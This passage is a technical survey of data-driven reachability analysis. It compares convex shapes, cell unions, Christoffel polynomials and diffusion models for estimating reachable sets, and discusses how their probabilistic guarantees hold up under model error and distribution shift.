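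The reported sizes do not settle the comparison either, because each shape's total size is divided by its own value at ρ = 0.5. All three grow by similar proportions, but this cannot show which shape is smaller. The totals also measure different things, since they add radii for discs and half-widths for zonotopes. The prescribed matrices $H$ and generators are not reported, and the result depends heavily on the generators, as the hexagon shows. A fairer test would tune ρ separately for each shape until the bounds agree, and then compare areas. Even that would reveal little about systems with six or twelve states, where a cube and a ball can differ by much more than the 57% maximum in the plane.

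### Where the generators come from

In a linear system with box-shaped uncertainties, the reachable set is exactly a zonotope. Its generators are the sides of the starting box and of every disturbance box, carried forward to the final step. With two states and 25 disturbances, there are 52 generators. Fitting a separate half-width for each would give 54 unknowns for one step, compared with five for a free ellipse. Diaconescu and colleagues build their generators this way from a known linear model, but they stop after a fixed number of steps.

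An analyst who trusts the proportions of such a set can fix them and let the solver adjust only the centre and one common scale, which leaves $n + 1$ unknowns regardless of the number of generators. Modares and colleagues use a linear program of this type to find the smallest shifted and scaled copy of a given set that contains all their scenarios.

Without a model, the generators' directions have to come from data. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025) encloses the data in a polytope and uses the vectors perpendicular to its faces as generators. This works well for box-like clouds. For slanted clouds in the plane, it leaves the zonotope's edges perpendicular to the polytope's, because a zonotope's edges run parallel to its generators. Generators parallel to the slanted edges would fit better. Similarly, when the walls are known in advance, a generator parallel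 to each wall gives the zonotope an edge that can lie flat against it, as the octagon's edges do. In three dimensions, a face that lies flat against a wall needs two generators parallel to that wall.

The count $d = n + m$ only applies if the analyst fixed the generators without looking at the runs used for the fit. Generators taken from those runs are extra unknowns that $d$ leaves out. The analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the generators from separate pilot runs, which can also supply the matrix $H$ of a fixed-form ellipsoid, for example from the covariance of their end states. Alternatively, the analyst can use the same runs to choose the generators or $H$ and to fit the set, then certify the result on a hold-out set.

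Lützow and colleagues show that a good choice of generators can reduce the number of runs needed. They fit zonotopes of possible disturbances and measurement errors to a model of an industrial robot with 12 states, using the same kind of linear program. One generator per uncertain quantity would have meant at least 24 unknowns. They instead used a few combined generators, with proportions taken from the standard deviations in two reserved trajectories, which left seven unknowns in two versions of the problem and 13 in a stricter one. By Devonport and Arcak's formula, at ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, this lowers the number of runs from at least 1,416 to 878 for the first two versions and 1,067 for the stricter one.

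Superfluous generators weaken a guarantee computed after solving less than one computed beforehand. In a pendulum test with five unknowns, Lützow and colleagues found only 2.2 to 2.7 support scenarios on average, because the solver set some half-widths to zero. A wait-and-judge bound reflects this automatically, since it depends on the number of support scenarios found.

The benefit of adding generators is also limited. In the plane, a regular octagon has only 5.5% more area than the disc inscribed in it, and a regular 16-sided polygon has 1.3% more. In higher dimensions, *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) explains that a polytope is a zonotope only if all its two-dimensional faces are symmetric about a point, which rules out the octahedron because its faces are triangles. For some sets, the approximation error of any zonotope stays above a fixed constant, however many generators it has.

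The free ellipsoid is a sensible default for a system with few states and no known structure, because it needs no pilot runs and the optimisation sets its orientation. With dozens of states it needs too many runs, so a fixed-form ellipsoid or a zonotope with a few well-chosen generators is more realistic. When the unsafe states lie behind flat walls in known positions, a zonotope can be better even in two dimensions.

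### Shapes in between

Some systems have both kinds of uncertainty, such as a vehicle with Gaussian position errors and a steering angle that cannot leave a fixed range. Kousik and colleagues proposed the *ellipsotope* for such cases. It divides the coefficients into groups and bounds the length of each group separately:

$$\{c + G\zeta : \|\zeta_J\|_p \le 1 \ \text{ for every group } J\}.$$

With $p = 2$ and a single group, an ellipsotope is an ellipsoid. If every coefficient forms its own group, it is a zonotope. Three coefficients in the groups {1, 2} and {3} give a cylinder. If the cylinder has radius 1 and height 2, its volume is 6.3, while the smallest box around it has volume 8 and the smallest ellipsoid has volume 10.9. Adding linear constraints on the coefficients also lets an ellipsotope represent the intersection of two others exactly. Zonotopes and ellipsoids cannot do this in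 general.

The scenario program hardly changes. Each group gets its own half-width $a_J$, and the constraint becomes $\|\zeta_J\|_2 \le a_J$. The program is still convex, but it changes from a linear program to a second-order cone program. As before, the coefficients don't count towards $d$, so $d$ is $n$ plus the number of groups. In three dimensions, the upright cylinder has five unknowns, compared with six for a box and nine for a free ellipsoid. In the half-space check, each group contributes $a_J\|G_J^\top h\|_2$. The analyst has to supply the generators, as with zonotopes, and also the grouping.

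Xie and colleagues use *constrained convex generators*, which allow a different norm for each group. They tested this version on a five-state linear system whose noise was a mixture of bounded and Gaussian parts, with the Gaussian part six times larger. Both methods estimated the unknown system matrices from 120 samples and then propagated sets for five steps. After the last step, the smallest box around the mixed-norm method's set had a volume of 0.00399. The zonotope-based method, which replaces the Gaussian part with a box, gave 0.885, about 222 times as much. The computation took 0.2 seconds instead of 276.

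The shape of the noise set explains only a small part of that factor, since a five-dimensional cube has about 6 times the volume of the ball that fits inside it. Most of the rest probably comes from how the methods estimate the system. The box applies to all 600 noise values in the data, whereas the ellipsoid applies only to the 30 combinations that affect the estimated matrices. The method also assumes a linear system and a known noise distribution, so for a black box the result shows only that the shape should match the uncertainty when the analyst knows its type.

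Other combinations include the sum of a zonotope and a single ellipsoid, one of several related classes listed in *Polyhedral Control Design*. *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (2025) converts ellipsoids, zonotopes and ellipsotopes into one common format, so an analyst could fit a different shape at each step of a tube and process them all with the same software.

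## What if the reachable set is bent, hollow or in several pieces?

Suppose a vehicle can pass a post on either side. When it draws level with the post, it is between 2 and 4 metres to the left or right of the post's centre, with every such position equally likely. The reachable set is therefore two separate intervals, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, and the post covers the positions from −0.5 to 0.5. On a line, every ellipsoid and zonotope is an interval. An interval that contains more than half of the probability has to include positions on both sides, so it also includes the post.

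A safety check would then report a possible collision, although the vehicle never touches the post. More runs or a different convex shape cannot remove this *false alarm*, because a convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. A convex estimate of a crescent-shaped reachable set similarly fills the space between the tips.

Any method that returns too large a set can raise false alarms. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) gives an example with a simulated inverted pendulum. Every simulation from one group of starting states ended inside the goal region, but the computed set extended beyond it, so verification failed.

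Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, attribute non-convex sets to obstacles that shape the starting set, logical rules and nonlinear dynamics. Their method replaces the zonotope's coefficients with products of powers, which lets the set bend. The result is guaranteed to contain the reachable set, but only for linear and polynomial systems with bounded noise.

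For a black box, the simplest remedy is to fit one convex shape to each piece. *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023) does this for prediction errors. The method estimates where the errors are dense, groups the dense points into clusters, puts an ellipsoid, box or convex hull around each cluster, and calibrates all the shapes together on separate data. A hollow set needs a different shape, such as the one in *Roundabout Constrained Convex Generators* (Xie, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2025), which is a convex set with an inner zone cut out.

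### Keeping the cells that runs hit

Dietrich and colleagues divide a region containing the reachable set into cells and keep every cell in which at least one sampled run ended. With half-metre cells, enough runs past the post would fill eight cells and leave the middle empty. This procedure solves a scenario program without needing a solver. Each cell has a variable between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the cell in the estimate. The program maximises the sum of these variables, subject to the variable being 0 for every cell where a run ended. The program is linear even though the resulting set can have any outline.

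For the Duffing oscillator, they used a 20 × 20 grid of cells with side 0.5. A thousand runs hit 67 cells, and the calculation took 1.7 seconds. At β = 10⁻⁹, their version of the non-convex scenario bound gives ε = 0.251 with 1,000 runs and 0.078 with 5,000. The wait-and-judge equation of Garatti and Campi lowers the 1,000-run value to about 0.133.

The measured coverage was 99.997%, which is hard to reconcile with the number of occupied cells ranging from 63 to 72 over 100 repetitions. Each sample must have missed some cells that a new run could hit, and a spread this large implies an average miss rate of at least about 0.3%.

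The grid becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Ten cells along each of six dimensions make a million cells, and if the runs are spread out, most runs have a cell to themselves and the bound approaches 1. Dietrich and colleagues describe such a grid for their six-state quadrotor, with 19 occupied cells and ε = 0.1125. But their formula gives that ε for 100 cells, which suggests that they divided only the plane of horizontal position and altitude. Each cell would then be 20 metres wide, far too coarse for flying between obstacles.

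### Adding up smooth bumps

Their second method, the sum of smooth bumps from the hold-out comparison, needs far fewer parameters. It keeps the points where $m$ bumps, called radial basis functions, add up to at least a threshold γ. The program chooses the centres $\mu_i$ and widths $\sigma_i$:

$$\min_{\mu,\sigma}\ \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^m \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_j-\mu_i\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\ge\gamma,\quad j=1,\dots,N.$$

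Dietrich and colleagues fixed γ at 0.25. A single bump then gives a ball of radius 1.67σ, so in the plane, when the discs are separate, the objective is proportional to their total area. For the post, two bumps centred at −3 and 3 with σ = 0.6 reproduce the two intervals and exclude the post. Two equal bumps join when their centres are less than about 4.1σ apart, because their tails then add up to more than 0.25 between them, whereas two discs of the same size would join only within 3.3σ. A few bumps can therefore form a curved shape.

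The program is not convex, so the result depends on the starting point. Dietrich and colleagues choose the starting centres with *k-means*, an algorithm that sorts the runs into $m$ groups and puts a centre at the mean of each. With 1,000 runs, the oscillator had between 5 and 24 support scenarios over 100 repetitions, giving bounds from about 5.6% to 13%. For the quadrotor, 1,000 runs took half an hour and gave ε = 0.125, and 2,000 runs took 3.3 hours and gave 0.065.

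The count of support scenarios may also be too low. As printed, the algorithm computes the centres once from all the runs, then deletes each run in turn and checks only whether the widths change. But every run moves the mean of its group slightly, so the final set depends on more runs than the count includes. Choosing the centres from separate pilot runs, or certifying the set on hold-out runs, avoids the problem.

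### A polynomial built from the samples

Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, describe the set with a polynomial that they can compute without an optimiser. The analyst picks an order $q$ and lists all products of powers of the states up to total degree $q$. For two states and $q = 2$, the list is $v(x) = (1, x_1, x_2, x_1x_2, x_1^2, x_2^2)$. The *moment matrix* averages the products of these entries over the samples:

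$$\hat M = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N v(z_i)\,v(z_i)^\top, \qquad C(x) = v(x)^\top \hat M^{-1} v(x).$$

The estimate contains every point where $C(x) \le \alpha$, and α is the largest value of $C$ at any sampled end state. The function $1/C$ is the *Christoffel function* of the samples. Its value at $x$ is the smallest average of $P(z_i)^2$ over the samples among polynomials $P$ of degree at most $q$ with $P(x) = 1$. When $x$ is far from the data, such a polynomial can be close to zero on all the samples, so $C(x)$ is large.

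With $q = 1$, $C(x)$ is 1 plus the squared distance from the samples' mean, measured in units of their covariance, and the set is an ellipsoid. Order 2 is enough to find the gap at the post. With very many runs, the averages of $x^2$ and $x^4$ are 9.33 and 99.2, and

$$C(x) = 1 + \frac{x^2}{9.33} + \frac{(x^2-9.33)^2}{12.09}.$$

The largest value of $C$ on the reachable set is 6.39, at $x = \pm 4$. At the post, $C$ is at least 7.85, so the estimate excludes the post. The estimate is the two intervals from −4 to −1.17 and from 1.17 to 4, which are longer than the true ones but stay well away from the post.

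The original guarantee comes from statistical learning theory. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of a family of sets is the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way, with any chosen subset inside a set and the rest outside. For sets that a polynomial of degree $2q$ defines, it is at most the number of coefficients, $\binom{n+2q}{n}$. A general theorem then says that a set from this family that contains all the samples has $V \le \varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ if

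$$N \ge \frac5\varepsilon\left(\ln\frac4\beta + \binom{n+2q}{n}\ln\frac{40}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

| States | Order $q$ | Coefficients | Runs for ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6,222 |
| 2 | 4 | 45 | 32,292 |
| 2 | 10 | 231 | 156,626 |
| 6 | 4 | 3,003 | 2,009,600 |
| 6 | 10 | 230,230 | 154 million |

The first row gives an ellipse, for which the scenario formula requires only 814 runs. For the Duffing oscillator, Devonport and colleagues used order 10. The calculation took 39 minutes on a laptop and 41 seconds on a machine with 96 cores. The estimate followed the curved outline of the samples and had a hole inside it. About one in 46,000 fresh runs ended outside the estimate, far below the guaranteed limit of 5%, so the bound is very conservative.

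For the quadrotor, only position and altitude mattered for safety. Fitting just those two coordinates reduced the number of runs from two million to 32,292 and the laptop time from 77 minutes to 78 seconds, and gave a slightly tighter result. The same method works for any shape, because the unused states do not enter the fit.

In the longer version of the paper, Devonport and colleagues cut the number of runs with a *PAC-Bayes* bound. It treats the coefficients as random and measures how far the data move their distribution from one chosen beforehand, rather than counting them. At ε = 0.1, the oscillator needed 11,000 runs instead of 70,307. The analyst can't know this number in advance, so the algorithm adds runs in batches until the bound is low enough. The same approach works when a general similarity function, or kernel, replaces the list of powers, in which case the VC dimension can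 be infinite. The kernel version took 30,000 runs and 506 seconds for the oscillator, compared with 13 seconds for the polynomial.

### Calibrating the polynomial

*Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi, 2023) computes $C$ from one group of runs and sets α to the largest value of $C$ on a second group. This is split conformal prediction with no scores discarded, so 405 calibration runs are enough for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, whatever the order or the number of states. The first group needs at least as many runs as $v(x)$ has entries, which is 66 for two states at order 10, because otherwise the moment matrix has no inverse.

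The 2021 theorem is presented as a conjecture because the same runs determine both the polynomial and its threshold. This doubt seems unfounded, because the VC argument covers every set in the polynomial family at once, including one that the analyst picks after seeing the data.

Their main test uses a reachable set of four squares, each with side 2, centred at (±2, ±2). They fitted the polynomial to 8,000 samples and calibrated it on 2,000, which gives ε = 0.23% at 99% confidence. They then measured the share of unreachable points, with both coordinates between −4 and 4, that the estimate included. It was 49.5% at order 6, 39.5% at order 10, 11.7% at order 15 and 7.2% at order 18. The smallest convex set containing the four squares is a box that would include 41.7%, so the polynomial is clearly better than that only at orders 15 and 18.

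Tebjou and colleagues also try to avoid splitting the data by recomputing the polynomial with each candidate point added. With 1,000 runs at order 15, this raised the share of unreachable points from 12.7% with an 800/200 split to 46.6%. They apply the same high-confidence bound, but its proof assumes that the calibration runs were not used to construct the score, which is not true here.

### Letting a diffusion model draw the boundary

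Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, replace the polynomial with a neural network. They add random noise to sampled states and train the network to predict the noise from the corrupted state and the time step. To score a candidate state, they add noise to it and average the squared error of the network's prediction over eight repetitions at each of three low noise levels. The error is small for states that resemble the training data and large for others.

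The guarantee comes from separate calibration trajectories and doesn't depend on how well the network has learned. At each time step, the method tests 2,000 thresholds and uses the smallest for which a statistical test rejects a miss rate above 0.1%. It divides a total failure probability of 0.2 equally among the steps, so we can be 80% confident that the sets at all steps each miss at most 0.1% of states.

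This confidence is much lower than in the scenario examples, but it would be easy to raise. The oscillator experiment had 200,000 calibration trajectories. By the binomial tail, about 155 of them may fall outside the estimate at each step, or about 110 if the total failure probability is lowered to 10⁻⁹. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers each of the 300 steps separately, so as many as 30% of trajectories could leave the estimate at some step.

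Huang and colleagues measure tightness as the area that the estimate and a reference set share, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. They used a million trajectories each for the quadrotor and for a Duffing oscillator with stronger forcing than in the earlier studies.

| Method | Oscillator | Quadrotor (position and altitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Christoffel polynomial | 0.381 | 0.583 |
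| Normalizing flow | 0.689 | not tested |
| Diffusion model | 0.887 | 0.827 |

A *normalizing flow* is another kind of neural network that learns a probability distribution. The comparison exaggerates the polynomial's disadvantage because its threshold was not calibrated in the same way. On the oscillator, the polynomial's set missed no test states, while the other two methods' sets could miss 0.08%. The diffusion model also needs a lot of data. It scored only 0.329 with 1,000 trajectories and 0.605 with 10,000, with a miss rate of 0.08% each time.

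The third system was a chemical reaction on a 64 × 64 grid with two concentrations at each point, which makes 8,192 state variables. The miss rate was 0.008%, and it stayed below 0.1% in 491 of 500 random splits of the data. Nobody can measure the volume of a set in so many dimensions, so Huang and colleagues added noise to real states instead. The estimate rejected almost all of the noisy states once the noise exceeded about 1% of the normal variation at each grid point. An alternative network, a variational autoencoder, rejected almost all of them only when the noise reached about 20%.

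### Tightness, cost and checking

With calibration or hold-out testing, every method needs the same number of runs for a guarantee, so the methods differ only in tightness, computation and the safety check.

| Method | Computation | Checking an unsafe region |
|---|---|---|
| One convex shape per piece | A convex program for each piece | A short formula for each piece and wall |
| Cell union | Sorting runs into cells | Comparing boxes one by one |
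| Sum of bumps | A non-convex program | Searching the region for the highest sum |
| Christoffel polynomial | Inverting one matrix | Proving a polynomial inequality |
| Diffusion model | Training a neural network | Scoring points one by one |

The polynomial needs no solver, but inverting its moment matrix becomes sensitive to numerical error at high orders. Devonport and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to keep the inversion stable. Huang and colleagues saw artificial ripples above order 14, and the overlap fell to 0.170 at order 20.

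Checking the reachable set against an unsafe region is hardest with the diffusion model, which can test whether a given state belongs to the set but gives no formula for the boundary. An engineer would have to score points throughout the unsafe region, which is feasible in two dimensions at 0.14 milliseconds per point but not in 8,192 dimensions. The score also contains random noise, so a state near the boundary may be classified as inside on one attempt and outside on the next. For systems with two or three state variables, the Christoffel polynomial with a calibrated threshold offers a better balance. For sets in a few well-separated pieces, one ellipsoid or zonotope per piece is simpler still.

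Tight estimates also remove a safety margin that convex sets happen to provide. Suppose one vehicle in a thousand drives straight into the post. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such vehicle. In that case, an interval around the runs would still include the post and correctly raise an alarm, but the cells, the bumps and the polynomial would all exclude it. Their guarantee at ε = 0.05 would still hold, because it does not rule out events this rare.

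## What happens when the model is learned or the deployed system differs from the sampled one?

Suppose an engineer learns a model of a cart from old recordings, runs it 1,000 times and fits an interval to the end positions, which all lie between 9.9 and 10.1 metres. With β = 10⁻⁹, the scenario theorem limits the probability that another run of the model ends outside the interval to 2.4%. If the real cart is 3% faster than the model, its runs end between about 10.2 and 10.4 metres, all outside the interval. The theorem is still correct because it only concerns runs of the model.

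A guarantee covers whatever produced the samples. If the engineer samples the real cart, the guarantee covers the cart as long as its operating conditions stay the same. Samples from a simulator or a learned model give a guarantee about only that simulator or model. Some engineers instead train a neural network to classify states as safe or unsafe, and use simulated runs to measure how often it is wrong.

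### Guarantees that stop at the model

Even a guarantee that involves no probability may not cover all the differences between a learned model and the real system. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes sets that provably contain every prediction of a neural network that models a robot's motion. A planner uses these sets, for example to push a T-shaped block across a table. The proof assumes that the true starting state lies within a chosen distance of the estimated one. If the real table is more slippery than the one in the training data, the network makes further errors at later steps, and the proof does not cover them.

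The loss of coverage can be large. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports a test of a neural network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 1,000 computer-generated images, put an error region around each estimate. The regions contained the true orientation about as often as intended on other generated images, but only 9–13% of the time on real camera images taken under a sun lamp and 21–27% of the time on those taken in a light box. A navigation system would receive these wrong estimates with the same stated confidence as correct ones.

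### Calibrating the prediction error on real runs

Real trajectories can repair a learned model's guarantee if the analyst uses them to measure how wrong the model is. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* does this for systems with an unknown linear rule, inputs $u$ and random noise $w$:

1. Fit a linear model to a set of training trajectories by least squares.
2. For each trajectory, start the model at the recorded starting state and feed it the recorded inputs, without correcting it along the way. The difference between the recorded state and the prediction at step $k$ is the error $e(k)$.
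3. Divide each component of the error by its standard deviation at that step. The largest value over all steps and components is the trajectory's score.
4. Compute the scores of fresh calibration trajectories and use conformal prediction to choose a threshold $q$.
5. Pass the whole starting set and all allowed inputs through the model, which gives a zonotope for each step. Add a box whose half-widths are $q$ standard deviations.

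A trajectory with a score of at most $q$ stays inside the tube. Its prediction lies in the zonotope because its starting state and inputs are allowed, and its error lies in the box because its score is at most $q$. For ε = β = 0.05, the method needs at least 59 calibration trajectories, whatever the horizon. With 100 trajectories, the threshold is the second-largest score.

The main test used a system with five states and a horizon of five steps. The researchers fitted the model to 100 trajectories and calibrated on another 100, with starting states and inputs drawn uniformly from their allowed ranges. They then changed how the test trajectories started and which inputs they received. For comparison, they also calibrated a tube based on the distance of the recorded states from the model's zonotopes, and a tube that used no model. The tube without a model was a scaled box around the average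 trajectory, like the prescribed tube with one common scale described earlier. The table shows the share of test trajectories that stayed inside each tube.

| Change after calibration | Prediction error | Distance to the model's sets | Scaled box, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Every run starts at a corner | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| A feedback controller chooses the inputs | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
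| Corner start and constant extreme input | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |
| Volume at the last step | 0.0036 | 0.00062 | 0.00059 |

The model-free tube had a valid 95% guarantee, but its coverage fell to 11.3% with a different controller and starting point. A uniformly drawn start has all five coordinates in the outer tenth of their ranges only once in 100,000 runs, so the calibration data contained almost no information about corners. The tube built from prediction errors has about six times the volume, so it is roughly 40% wider in each direction.

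The paper explains its robustness by splitting the error into two sums:

$$e(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^{k-1-i}w(i) + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^{k-1-i}\,\Delta M\begin{bmatrix}\hat x(i)\\ u(i)\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $A$ is the true system matrix, $\hat x$ is the predicted state and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the true and fitted models. A new controller does not affect the first sum, which contains only noise, and can change the second only in proportion to the model error.

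The guarantee holds for every allowed controller if the second sum never exceeds η standard deviations and the analyst replaces $q$ with $q + 2\eta$. One η covers the difference between the calibration scores and the scores that noise alone would have produced, and the other covers the model error in the new trajectory. Computing η requires knowing the true system, and the paper leaves estimating it from data to future work.

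The test was also favourable because a linear model can match a linear system almost exactly. For nonlinear systems, the method fits a separate linear model with an offset at each time step. On a two-state example, the resulting set covered 99.96% of trajectories, while a single linear model for all steps gave a set 2.8 times as large. But that example had no inputs and its starting distribution stayed the same, so it provides no evidence about robustness to a new controller.

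The paper also compares its tube with a method that keeps every linear model consistent with the data and the true noise bound. That method's final set was 2.6 times as large for one kind of noise and 47 million times as large for another, but it covers every possible noise sequence, while the paper's tube covers 95% of trajectories.

Calibration also works for more complicated models. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) trains a neural network to predict zonotopes and enlarges them by a margin computed from recorded outputs. One version uses a separate margin for each step and another uses a single margin for the whole horizon, and both guarantee coverage on average. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) considers a controller that takes the system outside the region where the data were collected. It assumes that the distribution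 of the model's errors changes gradually with the state and input. The loss of coverage then depends on how densely the calibration points fill the region.

### Adding uncertainty until the model reproduces the data

Engineers often want to keep a physical model even though it is slightly wrong. The zonotope method that Lützow and colleagues tried on an industrial robot keeps the model's equations and adds uncertainty to the starting state, the inputs and the equations' outputs. A linear program finds the smallest uncertainty sets that let the model account for every measured run.

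How closely a model must match a measured run depends on the purpose. *Reachset conformance* only requires each measured output to lie in the model's reachable set for that step. *Trace conformance* requires the model to be able to produce the whole sequence of outputs. For example, a pendulum that is displaced once from rest, by either $a$ or $-a$, and then stays put has the reachable set $\{-a, a\}$ at steps 1 and 2. The sequence $(a, -a)$ fits both sets, but the pendulum can never produce it. *Simulation conformance* is stricter still, because the model must also reproduce the internal states. Reachset conformance is enough to show that a system avoids an unsafe region.

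The scenario theorems then bound the probability that the model fails to account for a new run. When five uncertainty sizes are fitted to 500 measured runs, this probability is at most 5%, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. In a test with a simulated quadrotor that was 5% heavier than its model, uncertainty sets fitted to 100 runs accounted for about 95% of new ones. The method has to compensate for using a linearised model in its linear program. Without this compensation, coverage under the strictest requirement fell from about 90% to 70% as the disturbances grew sixteenfold. The compensation made the sets 7–30% larger.

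A conformant model is more flexible than a tube, because an engineer can use it to compute reachable sets for planned but unrecorded inputs. But the probability bound still refers to runs from the same source as the measured ones. Lützow and colleagues point out that if engineers design the test inputs to excite the system strongly, the bound applies to such inputs and not to normal operation.

### Checking a learned safety function

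Hamilton–Jacobi methods compute a *value function*. For each starting state, it gives the smallest distance to danger along the trajectory when the system is steered as well as possible. A value of zero or less means no steering can prevent an accident, and these states form the *backward reachable tube*. Computing the function on a grid becomes impractical above about five state variables, so researchers train a neural network to approximately satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The network also supplies a steering rule. Errors in the network can make an unsafe state look safe.

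Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use samples to correct errors in a neural network's estimate of a reachable tube. The paper was published at a conference in 2024, and several researchers have criticised its use of conformal prediction. Its main example has three cars that must not come within 0.25 units of each other, with nine state variables in total. Lin and Bansal choose a level δ and treat a state as safe only if the network's value is at least δ. Then they draw states from this candidate safe set, simulate each one with the learned steering rule and count the collisions. If there are too many, they raise δ, which shrinks the set.

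An earlier version of the method accepted only sets with no accidents in the sample, so a few network errors could make the certified set very small. Allowing accidents lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. Of the 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 (0.020%) led to an accident, and binomial tail inversion gives an upper bound of 0.026% on the accident probability at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

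Criticism of the conformal argument does not affect these numbers, because Lin and Bansal's formula is the same as the one for hold-out testing. Trying several levels also makes little difference at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

When the network is inaccurate, raising δ may leave almost no certified set. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the network on simulated outcomes, giving very little weight to overcautious errors, and then test it on fresh samples. With violations limited to 0.01%, retraining increased the certified volume by 2.3% for the cars and by 9.6% for a rocket landing. For a rocket that also had to avoid forbidden zones, the original network gave no certifiable set, and the retrained one gave a set with a volume of 0.19.

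The 0.026% is a share of the safe set's volume and does not measure how often accidents will happen in use. Cars that always start from the same state within that share would collide every time. The simulations also use known equations without disturbances. Chilakamarri and colleagues extend the approach to black-box simulators, where they cannot solve for the best steering directly. For each of 500,000 sampled pairs of a state and a value-function gradient, they try 10,000 inputs and record which one increases the value fastest. They train a network on these results to replace the formula for the best input, then use samples to correct the level of the value function as before.

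### Certifying during a drone race

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks while the system is running. In its example, a simulated race between two drones with 12 states, one drone has to overtake the other and fly through a gate. A learned policy controls the drone in states that pass the check, and a slower model-based planner takes over elsewhere.

Before the race, one method draws 158 pairs of nearby starting states and flies both states in each pair with the same inputs. The largest distance between paired trajectories at each step shows how far a small initial difference can grow. The method subtracts a corresponding margin from the safety values along a planned flight and treats the policy as safe where the result is still positive. During the race, it adds a ball of states near the edge of this region. It simulates 158 states from the ball,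 shrinks the ball to exclude any that fail, and repeats with new samples until none fail.

They report violation levels of 10% with β = 0.001 for both checks. The level for the ball is higher than necessary, since 158 runs without a failure give 4.3%, or 5.7% after allowing for ten attempts. The level for the larger region is too low, because it holds for each step separately and the margin has to be right at all 30 simulated steps together. If we treat the 30 distances as one program with 30 unknowns, 158 pairs guarantee only that the violation probability is below about 30%. The true probability is probably far lower, because a pair that drifts apart early tends to stay apart.

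Smith and colleagues state that their bounds apply to the distributions they sampled from, not to the states the drone meets in flight. The policy steers the drone towards states that uniform sampling may rarely produce. In 500 simulated races, their method still succeeded more often than any of the controllers they compared it with. Computation averaged 126 milliseconds per control step, longer than the 100 milliseconds available.

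### Moving every run a little

Calibration needs data from the real system. Without such data, an analyst can ask how much the real trajectories can differ from the simulated ones before the guarantee fails.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, consider an opponent who may move each new data point by up to a distance $R$ before it is checked. Let $V_R$ be the probability that the opponent can push a new trajectory out of the tube. To bound $V_R$, the analyst counts the sampled trajectories that the opponent could push out, plus those that lie exactly on the boundary in the fitting program. Inserting this count, the *adversarial complexity* $s_R$, into the upper bound for relaxed programs, $\bar\varepsilon$, gives $V_R \le \bar\varepsilon(s_R)$ with confidence 1 − β.

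The theorem applies to an ordinary tube, fitted without considering such moves, but the tube's complexity may be high. Fitting the tube to a few shifted copies of each trajectory lowers the complexity but makes the tube larger, and the bound still covers all moves up to $R$, not only the copies. On flight data, a predictor that Campi and colleagues trained on shifted copies was 18% wider than the ordinary one, and its adversarial bound was a quarter as high.

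Pantazis and Chong apply the same theorem to reachable tubes. The errors of up to 0.03 in their shape experiment are moves of this kind, and they fitted the tube to the four corner cases. They shift all steps of a trajectory by the same offset, which is no weaker than shifting each step differently, because a trajectory leaves the tube as soon as one of its states does.

### From moved runs to a different distribution

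The bound for moved trajectories also gives one for a changed distribution. Let $P$ be the sampling distribution and $P'$ the distribution of real trajectories. Imagine pairing each simulated trajectory with a real one, so that the simulated partners follow $P$ and the real partners follow $P'$. There are many ways to do this. The *Wasserstein distance* between $P$ and $P'$ is the smallest average distance between partners that any pairing can achieve:

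$$W(P,P') = \inf_{Q}\ E_Q\big[\,d(x,x')\,\big],$$

where $Q$ ranges over all pairings. One can picture it as the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a tube, the distance between two trajectories should be their largest gap at any step, to match the moves described above.

Suppose this distance is at most μ. Then some pairing has an average distance of μ, or exceeds it by an arbitrarily small amount. By Markov's inequality, at most a share μ/$R$ of the pairs are more than $R$ apart. If a real trajectory $x'$ leaves the tube, there are two possibilities. Its partner $x$ may be within $R$ of it, in which case an opponent could have pushed $x$ out of the tube. This has probability at most $V_R$. Otherwise the partners are more than $R$ apart, which has probability at most μ/$R$. Adding the two gives the violation probability $V'$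 for the real system:

$$V' \le V_R + \frac{\mu}{R} \le \bar\varepsilon(s_R) + \frac{\mu}{R}.$$

The confidence is still 1 − β. The distribution $P'$ can depend on the fitted tube because the argument holds for any $P'$ within a distance of μ.

The analyst can choose $R$, but a small $R$ makes μ/$R$ large, and a large $R$ lets the opponent push out more trajectories. For example, suppose the real end states of the earlier system, each the sum of 12 disturbances, differ from the simulated ones by μ = 0.02. The interval fitted to the system's 1,510 runs has a half-width of 6.7.

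| $R$ | Complexity | $\bar\varepsilon(s_R)$ | μ/$R$ | Bound on $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
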